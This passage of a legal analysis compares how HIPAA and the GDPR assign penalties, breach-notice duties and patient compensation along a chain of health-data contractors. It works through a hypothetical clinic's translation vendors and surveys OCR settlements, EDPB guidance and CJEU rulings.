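HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces these rules, but it can penalise a business associate only for certain violations. HHS lists ten, which fall into four groups.

| Subject | What OCR can penalise a business associate for |
|---|---|
| Handling data | Using or disclosing PHI without permission; not limiting PHI to the minimum necessary; violating the Security Rule |
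| Subcontractors | Not having proper agreements with them; not taking reasonable steps when it knows of their violations |
| Informing others | Not reporting a breach to the covered entity or business associate above it; not supplying an electronic copy of a patient's data when required; in some circumstances, not accounting for disclosures |
| Investigations | Not giving HHS records, access or cooperation; retaliating against someone who complains |

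The Security Rule is the most demanding requirement. It requires a company that holds electronic PHI to assess its risks, control access, record activity in its systems and appoint a security official, among other measures. The company may consider its size and resources when choosing safeguards, but D would have to assess its risks even if it were a lone developer.

Other duties exist only in the contract. They include helping to correct a patient's record, returning data when the contract ends, and carrying out any of the clinic's own privacy duties that the contractor has taken on. If A failed to return the letters, the clinic could sue A for breach of contract, but that failure is not on OCR's list. Sometimes OCR can act only against the covered entity. For example, HIPAA limits the fee for giving patients a copy of their record, but if A handled a request and charged too much, OCR could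 penalise only the clinic.

A business associate may use PHI only as its agreement or another law allows, so a use that breaches the agreement can also violate HIPAA. If A trained a model on the letters despite the prohibition, the clinic could sue for breach of contract and OCR could penalise A. But OCR could not normally penalise A for breaking a promise to translate accurately. The Security Rule protects the "integrity" of data, which it defines as freedom from unauthorised alteration or destruction. A mistranslation made during authorised work does not fit that definition well, so HIPAA offers little help with Harm 2.

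The size of a penalty depends on how blameworthy the violation was. The eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* sets the lowest range at $100 to $50,000 per violation, for a company that did not know of the violation and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. The minimum rises to $1,000 if the company knew or should have known, to $10,000 for wilful neglect that it corrects within 30 days, and to $50,000 for wilful neglect that it does not correct in that time. The yearly maximum for violations of the same provision is $1.5 million. HHS adjusts all these amounts for inflation, and in 2019 OCR announced that it would apply lower yearly caps to the three less serious tiers.

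HHS expects to count an unlawful disclosure as one violation for each patient affected, and inadequate safeguards as one violation for each day they continue. A single leak can involve both. But OCR cannot impose a penalty if there was no wilful neglect and the company corrected the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known about it.

### Liability for a contractor's violations

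A company may also have to pay a penalty for what its contractor did. A covered entity is liable for violations by its legal agents if they were doing the work it gave them. Business associates are liable for their subcontractors on the same basis.

HHS uses the control test from general agency law to decide whether A is the clinic's legal agent. The clearest sign of control is authority to give instructions after the work has begun. A is generally an agent if the contract gives the clinic that authority, and generally not if the clinic's only options are to renegotiate the contract or sue. The right to control A counts even if the clinic never uses it, and calling A an independent contractor makes no difference.

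Expertise also affects whether a contractor counts as an agent. HHS gives the example of a small provider that hires a company to remove identifying details from its records. The provider probably doesn't know enough to direct the work, so the company is probably not its agent. By the same reasoning, a clinic that cannot read the original letters would struggle to direct their translation.

AI agents take instructions throughout their work, so the open question of whether the clinic controls A or only A's software matters here too. If instructing an agent counts as controlling A, clinics that supervise their agents closely will be liable more often than clinics that don't.

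A client can still be liable when its contractor makes a mistake or even disobeys it. HHS considers that a legal agent is generally still acting within its role if it works carelessly or ignores a specific instruction, but is outside that role if it acts solely for its own benefit or a third party's. If A were the clinic's legal agent and sent letters to a service the clinic had prohibited, the clinic could still face a penalty.

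Before 2013, a covered entity was not liable for a business associate that acted as its agent if their contract met HIPAA's requirements, the covered entity did not know of a pattern of violations, and it had taken any action the rules required. Relias Media's *HIPAA Regulatory Alert*, a trade newsletter, called this an "important, limited exception". HHS removed the exception so that a covered entity that delegates a HIPAA duty remains liable if its agent does not perform it. HHS also pointed out that principals are ordinarily liable for their agents and that the penalty statute contains the same principle.

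Under the old rule, a clinic that directed A closely and had a proper contract was not liable for an isolated leak by A, even if it could easily have prevented it. The clinic also had a reason not to look for violations, because if it discovered a pattern of them, it would have to act or lose that protection. Now it can be liable even with a proper contract and no suspicion of a problem, so it has a stronger reason to prevent violations.

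However, the change gives clients a reason to avoid controlling their contractors. The clinic can reduce its risk of liability by giving up the right to direct A and buying a fixed service on A's terms, but then it may be unable to step in when something goes wrong. Commenters also worried about the cost of working out which contractors were legal agents. One argued that covered entities would be strictly liable for third parties they did not control. HHS answered that such parties are not agents, so the rule does not make their clients liable for them. Direct liability partly makes up for the clients' lack of control, since it gives A, B and D each a reason to take care.

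### Who broke HIPAA in the leak?

Suppose the clinic signed a proper agreement with A, A with B, and B with C, but B simply accepted D's standard terms, which disclaim all liability and do not mention health data. D then left the letters of 1,000 patients on a badly secured server, where outsiders found them.

| Party | Agreement needed | Likely violation | Could OCR penalise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
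| Clinic | With A: signed | None | Only if the violation was by its legal agent |
| A | With B: signed | None, unless it ignored a known pattern of violations | Yes if it did so, or if B was its legal agent |
| B | With C: signed; with D: missing | Giving PHI to D without the required assurances | Yes |
| C | With any subcontractor that handles PHI | None connected with the leak | No |
| D | With any subcontractor that handles PHI | Inadequate safeguards | Yes |

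B broke the rules before the leak, when it sent D the first letter without the required assurances. Under the eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, an impermissible disclosure counts as a breach unless the company shows a low probability that the data have been compromised. So B arguably had to tell A about its use of D even if nothing had leaked. The flow-down duty could have prevented the leak, because D might have refused to sign a proper agreement and B would have had to find another converter. But D might have signed and left its server as it was.

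D's disclaimer affects what B can recover from D but does not prevent OCR from imposing a penalty. D's better argument is that it had no reason to know its users were uploading medical letters. This could put D in the lowest penalty tier, or let it avoid a penalty if it fixed the problem within 30 days. B cannot make that argument because it knew what the letters were. If OCR found no wilful neglect and counted one violation per patient, B's penalty would start at $1 million on the regulation's base amounts, although the lower yearly caps could reduce it considerably. OCR can also settle for less.

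When several companies are responsible for a violation, the regulation provides for a penalty against each. If OCR penalised both B and D, then unlike under joint and several liability, D's payment would not reduce what B owed.

D must report the leak to B, B to A, and A to the clinic, which must notify each affected patient. Each company must act without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach, so these periods can add up. If A is the clinic's legal agent, however, the clinic's 60 days start when A discovers the breach, or should have. The clinic must also notify HHS, and prominent local media if more than 500 of the patients live in the same state. Although the clinic broke no rule, it has to do this work and will probably lose some trust.

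OCR can find out what happened more easily than the patients can, because it can demand records from every business associate. The agreements show who was supposed to receive data from whom. Companies must keep their Security Rule documentation for six years. But B has no agreement with D, so OCR would have to identify D from B's logs or from D's own report of the leak.

### What patients can claim

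The penalties go to the government. The HITECH Act required HHS to find a way to share them with the people harmed, but in the Omnibus Rule HHS left this to a future rule. The patients therefore get no compensation for their total loss of 200,000, however large the penalties are.

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. A federal appeals court held this in *Acara v. Banks* (2006), and other courts have agreed. HHS enforces HIPAA, and since the HITECH Act, state attorneys general can also bring civil cases on behalf of residents. A patient can complain to HHS, normally within 180 days of when they knew or should have known of the violation. HHS must investigate if its preliminary review suggests wilful neglect, and may investigate otherwise. But the complaint must name the offender, and these patients know only the clinic, which probably did nothing wrong.

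Patients can still sue under state law. HIPAA overrides conflicting state law but leaves stricter state privacy rules in force, including rules made by judges, according to the eCFR. In *Byrne v. Avery Center for Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2014), a patient sued a clinic that had released her records in response to a subpoena without telling her. Connecticut's highest court held that HIPAA did not block her negligence claims and that HIPAA's rules could help define the care a provider should take. If a court applied this reasoning to B, the missing agreement with D would be evidence of carelessness. The patients would still have to show that B owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused their loss.

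The amount patients can recover depends on the state. California's medical confidentiality law lets a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of records without proving a loss, but the state's courts require proof that an unauthorised person viewed the records. If the patients could prove this for all 1,000 records, they could claim $1 million, five times what they lost. In states where patients must prove their loss, each claim is worth only $200, so a lawyer is unlikely to take the case unless the patients can sue as a group.

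## What does the record of HIPAA enforcement against contractors show?

OCR has rarely used its power over contractors, and when it has, it has nearly always been for lapses in their own security. Since business associates became directly liable in 2013, OCR has settled with at least fourteen of them, which together paid about $4.6 million over breaches involving some 26 million people. Montefiore, a New York hospital system, alone paid $4.75 million in 2024 after an employee stole the records of 12,517 patients.

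HHS's *Resolution Agreements* lists OCR's cases up to August 2025. Many of the figures below come from a trade publication's summary, The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Violation Cases*, which covers penalties up to April 2026. All fourteen contractors settled without admitting a violation, so the last column gives the duties OCR believed they had broken. Some of the head counts are estimates.

| Contractor | Breach | Settlement announced | People | Paid | Per person | Duty at issue |
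|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Health Care Services | 2014 | 2016 | 412 | $650,000 | $1,578 | Risk analysis, safeguards |
| Filefax | 2015 | 2018 | 2,150 | $100,000 | $47 | Protecting paper records |
| Medical Informatics Engineering | 2015 | 2019 | 3.5 million | $100,000 | $0.03 | Risk analysis |
| CHSPSC | 2014 | 2020 | 6.1 million | $2,300,000 | $0.38 | Risk analysis, monitoring, response to a known breach |
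| MedEvolve | 2018 | 2023 | 230,572 | $350,000 | $1.52 | Unlawful disclosure, risk analysis, agreement with a subcontractor |
| iHealth Solutions | 2017 | 2023 | 267 | $75,000 | $281 | Unlawful disclosure, risk analysis |
| Doctors' Management Services | 2017–18 | 2023 | 206,695 | $100,000 | $0.48 | Unlawful disclosure, risk analysis, monitoring |
| Elgon Information Systems | 2023 | 2025 | 31,248 | $80,000 | $2.56 | Risk analysis |
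| Virtual Private Network Solutions | 2021 | 2025 | 23,868 | $90,000 | $3.77 | Risk analysis |
| Health Fitness Corporation | 2015–18 | 2025 | 4,304 | $227,816 | $53 | Risk analysis |
| Comstar | 2022 | 2025 | 585,621 | $75,000 | $0.13 | Risk analysis |
| BST | 2019 | 2025 | 170,000 | $175,000 | $1.03 | Risk analysis |
| MMG Fusion | 2020 | 2026 | 15 million | $10,000 | under $0.001 | Unlawful disclosure, risk analysis, telling clients |
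| Consociate | 2020–21 | 2026 | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 | Risk analysis |

Thirteen of the fourteen cases involved a risk analysis, the Security Rule's required assessment of the dangers to patients' data. The exception was Filefax, a records company whose paper files ended up at a recycling plant. A missing risk analysis is easy to prove because a company either has the document or doesn't. In 2024, OCR began an initiative focused on this duty. Only MedEvolve's case concerned what a contractor must do before it passes data to another company.

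The payments had little to do with the number of people involved. Catholic Health Care Services, which managed nursing homes, paid $650,000 over the theft of one unsecured iPhone, according to the law firm Foley Hoag. Comstar, which handles billing for ambulance services, paid $75,000 in a case involving more than half a million people.

It isn't clear that OCR treats contractors more gently than their clients. In April 2026 HHS announced Consociate's settlement along with three with covered entities. Consociate paid the least of the four, but its payment per person was slightly more than the $1.53 that Assured Imaging, a screening company, paid over a similar attack.

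### MedEvolve

MedEvolve, an Arkansas company, sold billing and practice-management software to medical practices. From 1 January 2018 anyone on the internet could reach one of its file servers, which held data on patients of two clients. MedEvolve discovered this on 4 May and reported it to OCR in July. OCR had evidence that at least one outsider had looked at both clients' data.

According to HHS's *MedEvolve, Inc. Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan*, the investigation pointed to three violations. MedEvolve had disclosed the data, its risk analysis was not thorough enough, and it had no business associate agreement with one of its subcontractors. It paid $350,000 and agreed to two years of supervision, during which it had to redo its risk analysis, write procedures for business associate agreements and train its staff.

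MedEvolve is the closest published case to the leak in the clinic's chain. Like B, which sent letters to D without a proper agreement, MedEvolve lacked a proper agreement with its subcontractor, though it was one hop nearer to the patients. The case confirms that OCR will hold a contractor to its flow-down duty. But HHS did not name the subcontractor or connect it with the open server. It also did not divide the $350,000 payment among the three violations, so the missing agreement may have added a great deal to the total or almost nothing.

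### MMG Fusion

Dental practices used MMG Fusion's software to communicate with their patients. In December 2020 a hacker broke into the company's systems and accessed the names, addresses, dates of birth and appointment times of about 15 million people. MMG did not tell the practices, so they had no way of knowing they had a breach to report.

OCR opened an investigation in March 2023, after a complaint about the unreported breach and the posting of patients' data on the dark web. It settled three years later. According to HHS (2026), OCR considered MMG's finances and accepted $10,000 and three years of supervision. MMG also had to assess the 2020 attack and notify its clients "to the extent possible". Some practices may therefore have first heard of the breach more than five years after it happened.

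OCR came fairly close to running out of time. It must impose a penalty within six years of a violation, and when it settled, it had about nine months left to penalise a disclosure made in December 2020. If nobody had complained, MMG might have avoided any penalty by staying silent.

The settlement also shows that direct liability can achieve little against a contractor without money. If D is a lone developer, OCR might accept a similarly small sum, which gives D less reason to spend money on security. But a contractor that goes out of business may still have to pay, as Filefax did when it paid $100,000 after closing.

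### Clients without an agreement

OCR has penalised clients for missing agreements more often than it has penalised contractors. The HIPAA Journal lists about a dozen such cases, with payments from $31,000 to $3 million, though the largest payments also covered other failings. North Memorial, a Minnesota hospital group, paid $1.55 million in 2016 over a 2011 breach in which a thief stole a laptop from a contractor's employee. OCR could not hold the contractor directly liable because the breach came before the 2013 rule. Also in 2016, Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic paid $750,000 for giving a vendor data on 17,300 patients without an agreement.

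Some of these cases began with concerns about the contractor. While investigating Filefax, OCR examined one of the company's clients, the Center for Children's Digestive Health, and found no signed agreement between them. The center paid $31,000. Steven Porter, a Utah doctor, reported a records company for blocking access to patients' data until he paid a bill. OCR found that his practice had no agreement with the company and no proper risk analysis, and the practice paid $100,000. The records company does not appear among the firms that OCR penalised. Other small practices could reasonably conclude that reporting a vendor is risky.

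Advanced Care Hospitalists, a Florida physicians' group, may offer the nearest parallel to B's use of D. It paid $500,000 in 2018 after sharing patients' data, without an agreement, with what OCR lists as an "unknown vendor".

Clients can also have to pay when an attack comes through a vendor. Hackers reached Northeast Radiology's image archive through a weakness at its vendor, Alliance HealthCare. Northeast paid OCR $350,000 to settle the case, because Northeast had not done a comprehensive risk analysis. The clinic could be in the same position if it never considered what might happen to its letters at A.

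### Penalties beyond the first contractor

No published OCR case clearly involves a penalty against a contractor two or more steps removed from the covered entity. That holds for OCR's list from 2008 to August 2025 and for The HIPAA Journal's summaries up to April 2026. The later settlements OCR announced in 2026 were with covered entities, including the health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts (HHS, June 2026) and the hospital group OSF (HHS, July 2026). *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes an October settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network.

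This evidence doesn't quite justify saying "never". Most of the summaries are only a few sentences long, and some leave out who the contractor's clients were. Virtual Private Network Solutions hosted data for other organisations. If any of those organisations were business associates, the company was a second-hop contractor for their data, but The HIPAA Journal does not identify them. OCR also closes many cases without publishing anything.

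Even so, MedEvolve's case suggests why such penalties are hard to find. OCR usually starts from a breach report or a complaint, and both tend to name a company near the patients. If that company has no agreement with its supplier, OCR already has a violation and can settle without investigating companies further down the chain. In the clinic's case, OCR would penalize B and might not penalize D, even though D left the server open.

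### Change Healthcare

The largest test of HIPAA's contractor rules is still unresolved. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, processes claims and payments for much of the US health system. In February 2024, a ransomware attack interrupted that work and exposed data on about 190 million people, the largest health data breach ever reported in the US. OCR opened an investigation the next month. More than two years later, The HIPAA Journal's list of penalties did not include the company, and OCR's subsequent settlements were with other organizations.

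Change is a clearinghouse, which makes it a covered entity, but it is also a business associate of many of the providers and health plans it serves. OCR could penalise it in either capacity, so the outcome may be weak evidence of how HIPAA is enforced against contractors. Under the six-year limit, OCR has until early 2030 to impose a penalty for violations at the time of the attack. BST, an accounting firm, discovered ransomware in December 2019 and settled in August 2025, according to HHS (2025). If Change's case takes as long as BST's or MMG's, a settlement would come in 2029.

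### States and class actions

State attorneys general have sometimes obtained much more than OCR from the same contractor. Medical Informatics Engineering, which sold electronic records software, paid OCR $100,000 over its 2015 breach and a group of states $900,000. States can also pursue a client and its contractor together. In October 2026, New York and Connecticut announced a $2.7 million settlement with a pediatric health network and the company that managed its IT, according to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*.

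The Perry Johnson companies, which transcribe and code medical records, run a business rather like B's. In November 2026 they settled with four states over a hack. Hackers had entered their systems in March 2023 with an employee's credentials and taken data on more than 13 million people. Smalley (2026) reports in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* that the companies' software recorded the hackers' movements but, because it was poorly configured, did not alert the security team. The theft went on for two months, and the companies allegedly learned of it from the hackers.

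Perry Johnson agreed to pay four states $300,000, about two cents per person. It will owe another $9.7 million if it does not make the required security reforms. For a contractor with limited funds, this seems a better design than MMG's settlement, since the company can spend its money on security and has a strong reason to. But the threat works only if the states check the reforms and the company could pay the larger sum.

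Class actions, unlike OCR's penalties and these state settlements, are primarily meant to compensate patients, and they can produce larger sums. The insurer Anthem paid OCR $16 million over its 2015 breach, the biggest HIPAA settlement on record, and $115 million to settle private lawsuits. Anthem was a covered entity, but patients can also sue contractors. OneTouchPoint, a mailing and printing vendor, agreed to a multi-million-dollar class settlement in September 2026 over a 2022 attack (Alder, 2026, *OneTouchPoint Agrees to Multi-Million Dollar Data Breach Settlement*). The breach affected more than 2.65 million people, so each million dollars of the settlement comes to less than 40 cents per person before lawyers' fees.

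Patients may also eventually get a share of HIPAA penalties. According to the law firm DWT, HHS now expects to propose its long-overdue rule on this in November 2027 and must still decide who counts as harmed and how much they should get. Patients would gain little from a share of most contractors' payments. MMG's entire $10,000, split among its 15 million patients, would come to less than a tenth of a cent each.

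### Why the penalties are few and small

OCR receives far more reports than it can investigate closely. In 2021 it received 34,077 complaints and 64,180 breach notifications, according to The HIPAA Journal, and in 2022 it resolved 22 cases with financial penalties. That is about one penalty for every 4,500 reports, although many reports involve no violation and some concern the same event.

Enforcement has also slowed. Fisher (2026) wrote in *Record Access Remains an Issue* in August that settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. OCR's list supports this. Of the 21 penalties the HIPAA Journal counts in 2025, OCR announced 16 in the first five months.

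Audits can find violations by contractors that nobody has reported. But a 2024 review by HHS's inspector general found that OCR's audits had checked only 8 of 180 HIPAA requirements, and none of the Security Rule's physical or technical safeguards. OCR cited limited money and staff. It resumed audits in 2025, after a gap of several years.

A shortage of staff explains the delays and the small number of cases better than it explains the small payments, which probably have more to do with penalty caps. Under the lower yearly caps that OCR announced in 2019, a company that should have known better but was not guilty of wilful neglect currently faces at most $146,053 a year in penalties for violations of the same provision.

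This considerably reduces B's potential penalty. At current rates, the penalty for disclosing 1,000 patients' letters would start at $1,461 per patient, or about $1.46 million, but the cap reduces it to $146,053. The cap would be the same for a million patients. MedEvolve's $350,000 payment also looks less lenient, because three provisions at today's cap come to about $438,000 for one year, although violations that lasted several years could have cost more.

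OCR can still demand larger sums under the caps. CHSPSC, which managed hospitals, paid $2.3 million in 2020, after the lower caps took effect. Solara, a medical supplier and covered entity, paid $3 million in 2025 over two breaches involving about 115,500 people. OCR can add up penalties across several provisions and years, and the limit is $2.19 million per provision each year for wilful neglect that a company does not correct.

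OCR also prefers to settle. In a settlement, the contractor usually pays less in exchange for accepting a supervised plan of reforms, and both sides avoid a formal hearing. OCR has reason to avoid hearings, since a federal appeals court threw out its $4.3 million penalty against the MD Anderson cancer center in 2021. But because every contractor in the table settled, no judge decided in these cases how far direct liability reaches or when a contractor answers for its subcontractor. The settlements also include little detail about what happened. Fisher complains that OCR's agreement with Lehigh Valley contains only the bare minimum of facts.

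A more optimistic explanation is that the rules mostly work. Contractors don't appear in OCR's list if they sign proper agreements and secure their servers, or if they fix a minor violation after advice from OCR. The MedEvolve settlement may also have led other companies to check their subcontracts. This explanation is hard to test because nobody publishes a count of business associate agreements or of the leaks they prevented.

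However, when OCR audited organisations in 2016 and 2017, it found that most did not fully comply with the duty to analyse risks. These audits are old and covered clients as well as contractors, but OCR later found the same failure at Consociate and MMG. If contractors often neglect a duty that concerns their own systems, they are unlikely to be much more careful about their subcontractors.

### Yearly checks on contractors

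HIPAA does not yet require companies to check on their contractors regularly. A proposed Security Rule that HHS published in January 2025 would require each client to obtain written verification, at least once every 12 months, that its contractor had certain technical safeguards in place. The clinic would need this verification from A, A from B, and B from C and D.

According to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026), the proposal would also require companies to encrypt data, use multi-factor authentication, keep an inventory of their technology, map their networks and audit their own compliance every year. Several of these measures address failures in the cases above. Perry Johnson, for example, did not use multi-factor authentication, according to New York's attorney general.

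None of this is law yet. The federal government's regulatory agenda now classes the rule as a "long-term action" and expects it in July 2027, although many web pages still give the earlier date of May 2026 or treat the changes as final. HHS finalised a separate set of changes to the Privacy Rule in November 2026, which are easily confused with this proposal. Those changes took almost six years from proposal to final rule (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*), so the July 2027 date may well slip too.

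HHS may also drop the yearly checks. OCR received nearly 5,000 comments on the proposal, and more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined an association of health technology executives in asking HHS to withdraw it. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that they objected to the cost and the deadlines. DWT expects HHS to adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones.

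If HHS keeps the requirement, it would probably help most between companies that already have a contract and a working relationship, such as the clinic and A. A would have to ask B for evidence each year instead of relying on a promise made when they signed. The clinic would still receive nothing directly from B or D. B could also easily fail to ask D for yearly verification if it never recognised D, its file converter, as a business associate.

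## How does the GDPR divide duties and damages along a chain?

Under HIPAA, the clinic may never learn that B and D exist, and the regulator's penalties don't compensate the patients. If the clinic and its four vendors were all based in the EU, the GDPR would bar B from using D without the clinic's permission. The patients could also claim their whole loss from any one of the companies responsible for the leak.

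### Controllers and processors

The GDPR gives each party duties according to its role. Article 4 (*GDPR recitals and articles*, 2017) defines a controller as the person or organisation that "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, and a processor as one that processes the data on a controller's behalf. Processing covers almost anything a company can do with data, including storing, altering, sending and deleting it.

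The clinic is the controller because it decides why its patients' letters need handling and who will handle them. A, B, C and D are all processors, because the term includes a processor's own processors, and so on down the chain. Lawyers usually call these later companies sub-processors. As under HIPAA, these roles belong to the companies and not to A's AI agent. If C used the letters to train its own models, it would become a controller for that purpose, but in this example none of the four does anything like that.

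### Permission and contracts

Article 28 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) allows the clinic to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper safeguards. The clinic and A need a written contract that states what data A will process, why and for how long. A must promise to process the data only on the clinic's "documented instructions", to keep them secure and confidential, to help the clinic answer patients' requests, and to delete or return the data when the work ends. A must also accept audits and inspections, which HIPAA leaves to negotiation. If A believes that one of the clinic's instructions breaks data protection law, it must tell the clinic immediately.

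A processor also needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor. A specific authorisation names the sub-processor and the task. If A asks for one and the clinic does not reply in time, A must treat the request as refused. A general authorisation allows A to choose sub-processors itself, but A must tell the clinic about each addition or replacement early enough for it to object. If the clinic does not reply, the change can go ahead.

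The controller must give the permission, so A's approval of D would not be enough. In practice, B would probably send its request to A, and A would forward it to the clinic. If the clinic approved B and C but nobody told it about D, B broke Article 28 when it sent D the first letter.

B also needed a contract with D that imposed the same data protection obligations the clinic imposed on A, because the GDPR, like HIPAA, has a flow-down duty. The wording can differ if the substance is the same, but D's standard terms would fall well short.

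Under Article 28(4), if a sub-processor fails in its obligations, the "initial processor" remains "fully liable to the controller" for that failure. The clinic does not have to show that A was careless or controlled the sub-processor. HIPAA has no equivalent rule, and under it A would pay a penalty for B's violation only if B was A's legal agent.

### Security, records and breach notices

Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures that suit the risk. An authority can therefore pursue D directly, as OCR can under HIPAA.

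Processors must also keep a record of each controller they work for. Companies with fewer than 250 employees are often exempt, but not if they process health data, so even a lone developer like D would have to record the clinic's name. D can do that only if B passes the name on. If every company obeyed this rule, an investigator could start from D's server and find the patients' clinic without reading any of the letters.

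When D discovers the leak, it must notify the controller, the clinic, "without undue delay". The clinic then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the leak, where feasible, to inform its national authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to patients is high, the clinic must also tell them without undue delay. These limits are tighter than HIPAA's 60 days at each step in the chain. But the regulation sets no fixed deadline for processors, and D's notice would probably have to pass through B and A before the clinic's 72 hours began.

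### How much must the clinic know about the chain?

Article 28 leaves open how far down the chain the clinic has to look. In 2024, Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a controller must identify every sub-processor or only the first ones in the chain, and how thoroughly it must check them. The EDPB is the body in which the EU's national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR.

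The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) is strictest about identifying processors. However low the risk, the clinic should always have readily available the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain, along with a description of what each one does. A should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

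The EDPB admits that the GDPR does not state this duty explicitly, but infers it from other duties that the clinic could not perform without the names. Patients can ask who received their data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that they are generally entitled to the actual names. If a patient has a record corrected or erased, the clinic must normally tell everyone who received it. The clinic also has to react quickly to a leak anywhere in the chain, and if B became insolvent or stopped answering, the clinic would need to contact C and D itself.

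The duty to check is more flexible, because the clinic must verify that every company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees, but how deeply it checks depends on the risk. It may rely on what A tells it unless the information looks incomplete or wrong, in which case it can send questionnaires, ask for certificates and audit reports, or visit. Since medical letters are sensitive, the clinic would struggle to justify a light check of a company that reads them. A must propose suitable sub-processors, but the clinic makes the final decision and remains responsible for verifying their guarantees.

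The clinic does not have to collect all the contracts between its vendors and their suppliers. It should ask for a copy if it doubts that a company complies, if a sub-processor suffers a breach, or if an authority wants to see the contract. It should also have a way of checking a sample. The EDPB cautions that a contract cannot prove a company has put its safeguards in place.

If C hosted its model outside the European Economic Area, the clinic would also have to decide whether the letters could leave the area, and be able to show an authority how the companies would protect them abroad.

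Processors have objected to the Opinion through their trade organisations. The law firm Slaughter and May describes its approach as largely "one-size-fits-all", because the same requirements apply to long-term, large-scale processing and to data incidental to a service. The firm also points out that controllers are responsible for many things that processors control from day to day. The burden can grow quickly with the length of the chain. If A used ten sub-processors and each of those used ten more, the clinic would need current details for 111 companies, any of which could change suppliers.

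The EDPB answers that checks vary with risk. The clinic could examine B closely but accept a certificate from a company that only stores encrypted backups. This addresses much of the complaint about checking, but not the complaint about names, because the clinic must know the names whatever the risk. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* makes the same distinction between absolute requirements and those that depend on risk.

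Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thinks companies can and should be pragmatic. The Opinion lets them agree on the format of the information, so they could share a single register, as long as processors actively alert the clinic to changes.

The demand for names seems reasonable when companies choose their suppliers in advance, because each company already knows whom it pays or whose tool it has installed and only has to pass the list up the chain. Checking those suppliers is harder, since a small clinic may not have anyone who can judge D's security, even with all the documents. EDPB opinions do not bind companies by themselves, but Slaughter and May expects the national authorities to follow this one.

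### When can an authority fine the clinic?

Article 83 sets a maximum fine of 10 million euros or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties on contracts, security and notices. A vendor with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore face a fine of up to 40 million euros for using an unauthorised sub-processor. For a lone developer the maximum would still be 10 million euros, but every fine must be proportionate. The maximum doubles to 20 million euros or 4% for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles.

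A Lithuanian case, C-683/21, concerned whether an authority can fine a controller for what its processor did. In March 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre to acquire a system for monitoring people exposed to Covid-19. A company built an app for this, and the centre's staff emailed the company about which questions to include. The centre never signed a contract for the app, bought it or authorised its release, but 3,802 people used it within two months. The data protection authority fined the centre 12,000 euros and the company 3,000. The centre argued that the company was the sole controller, while the company said it had only followed instructions.

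In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 5 December 2023* (2023), the Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the centre could be a controller even without a contract, because it had taken part in deciding why and how the app collected data. The centre would not be responsible for the public release if it had expressly objected beforehand. The CJEU left the Lithuanian court to establish the facts.

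The judgment also held that a controller is responsible for processing that others carry out on its behalf, so an authority can fine it for a processor's acts. It cannot be fined for those acts if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the controller's arrangements, or did something to which nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented. For a fine, the infringement must also be intentional or negligent. The CJEU explains that a controller can be at fault without realising that it is breaking the GDPR, if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. Its managers need not have known about the conduct.

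If the clinic had approved D without checks, an authority would have a good case for fining the clinic over the leak. If the clinic had prohibited unapproved sub-processors and B had used D anyway, it could argue that B departed from the clinic's arrangements. That argument would be weaker if the clinic had never asked A who else received the letters, because a controller that keeps no list of recipients would struggle to show that it had the chain under control.

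### What must the patients prove?

Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the GDPR to compensation. Non-material damage includes distress, so patients can claim even if they have lost no money. But they have to prove some damage. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case, C-300/21, that a breach alone is not enough, although the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

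The court has since ruled that fear of data misuse can be non-material damage, as the CJEU's press release *Cybercrime* (2023) announced. In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency, and data on millions of people appeared on the internet. Pingen (2024), in *ECJ*, recounts that several people sued because they feared that someone would misuse their data. The ruling also requires the controller to prove that its security was appropriate. This considerably helps the clinic's patients, because they could hardly prove anything about the security of a server they had never heard of.

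Still, patients cannot get compensation just by saying they are afraid. In June 2024 the court required proof of the fear and its negative consequences, according to Linklaters' *Allegation of fear does not justify compensation*. Compensation is also not meant to deter, so a court cannot increase an award to punish D for carelessness.

National law determines how courts calculate damages, as long as the award compensates the victim in full. Bristows reports that the Court of Justice, in a case about a hacked trading app, held that harm from a data breach is not inherently less serious than physical injury, but that courts may award a small sum if the harm is slight. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in November 2024 that about 100 euros might be appropriate for someone who had only lost control of their Facebook data. At that rate, 1,000 patients would receive 100,000 euros in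 total, half of the loss assumed for the leak at D.

Lawyers still disagree about how much proof the patients need. Wery (2026) argues in *Violation du RGPD* that victims get no damages without proof of concrete harm. Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the Court of Justice, took a view more favourable to victims in August 2026, when she spoke on television about a cyberattack on Latvia's road traffic authority. Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026) reports her view that all 1.2 million victims have a right to compensation for moral harm, even if nobody has misused their data yet. This was not a ruling, and it fits the case law only if the theft of a person's name and identity number counts as damage in itself, rather than only as a breach that might cause damage.

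Bringing claims of 200 euros one by one is as impractical in the EU as in the US. But the GDPR lets patients sue where they live and, if national law allows, have a non-profit organisation claim compensation for them.

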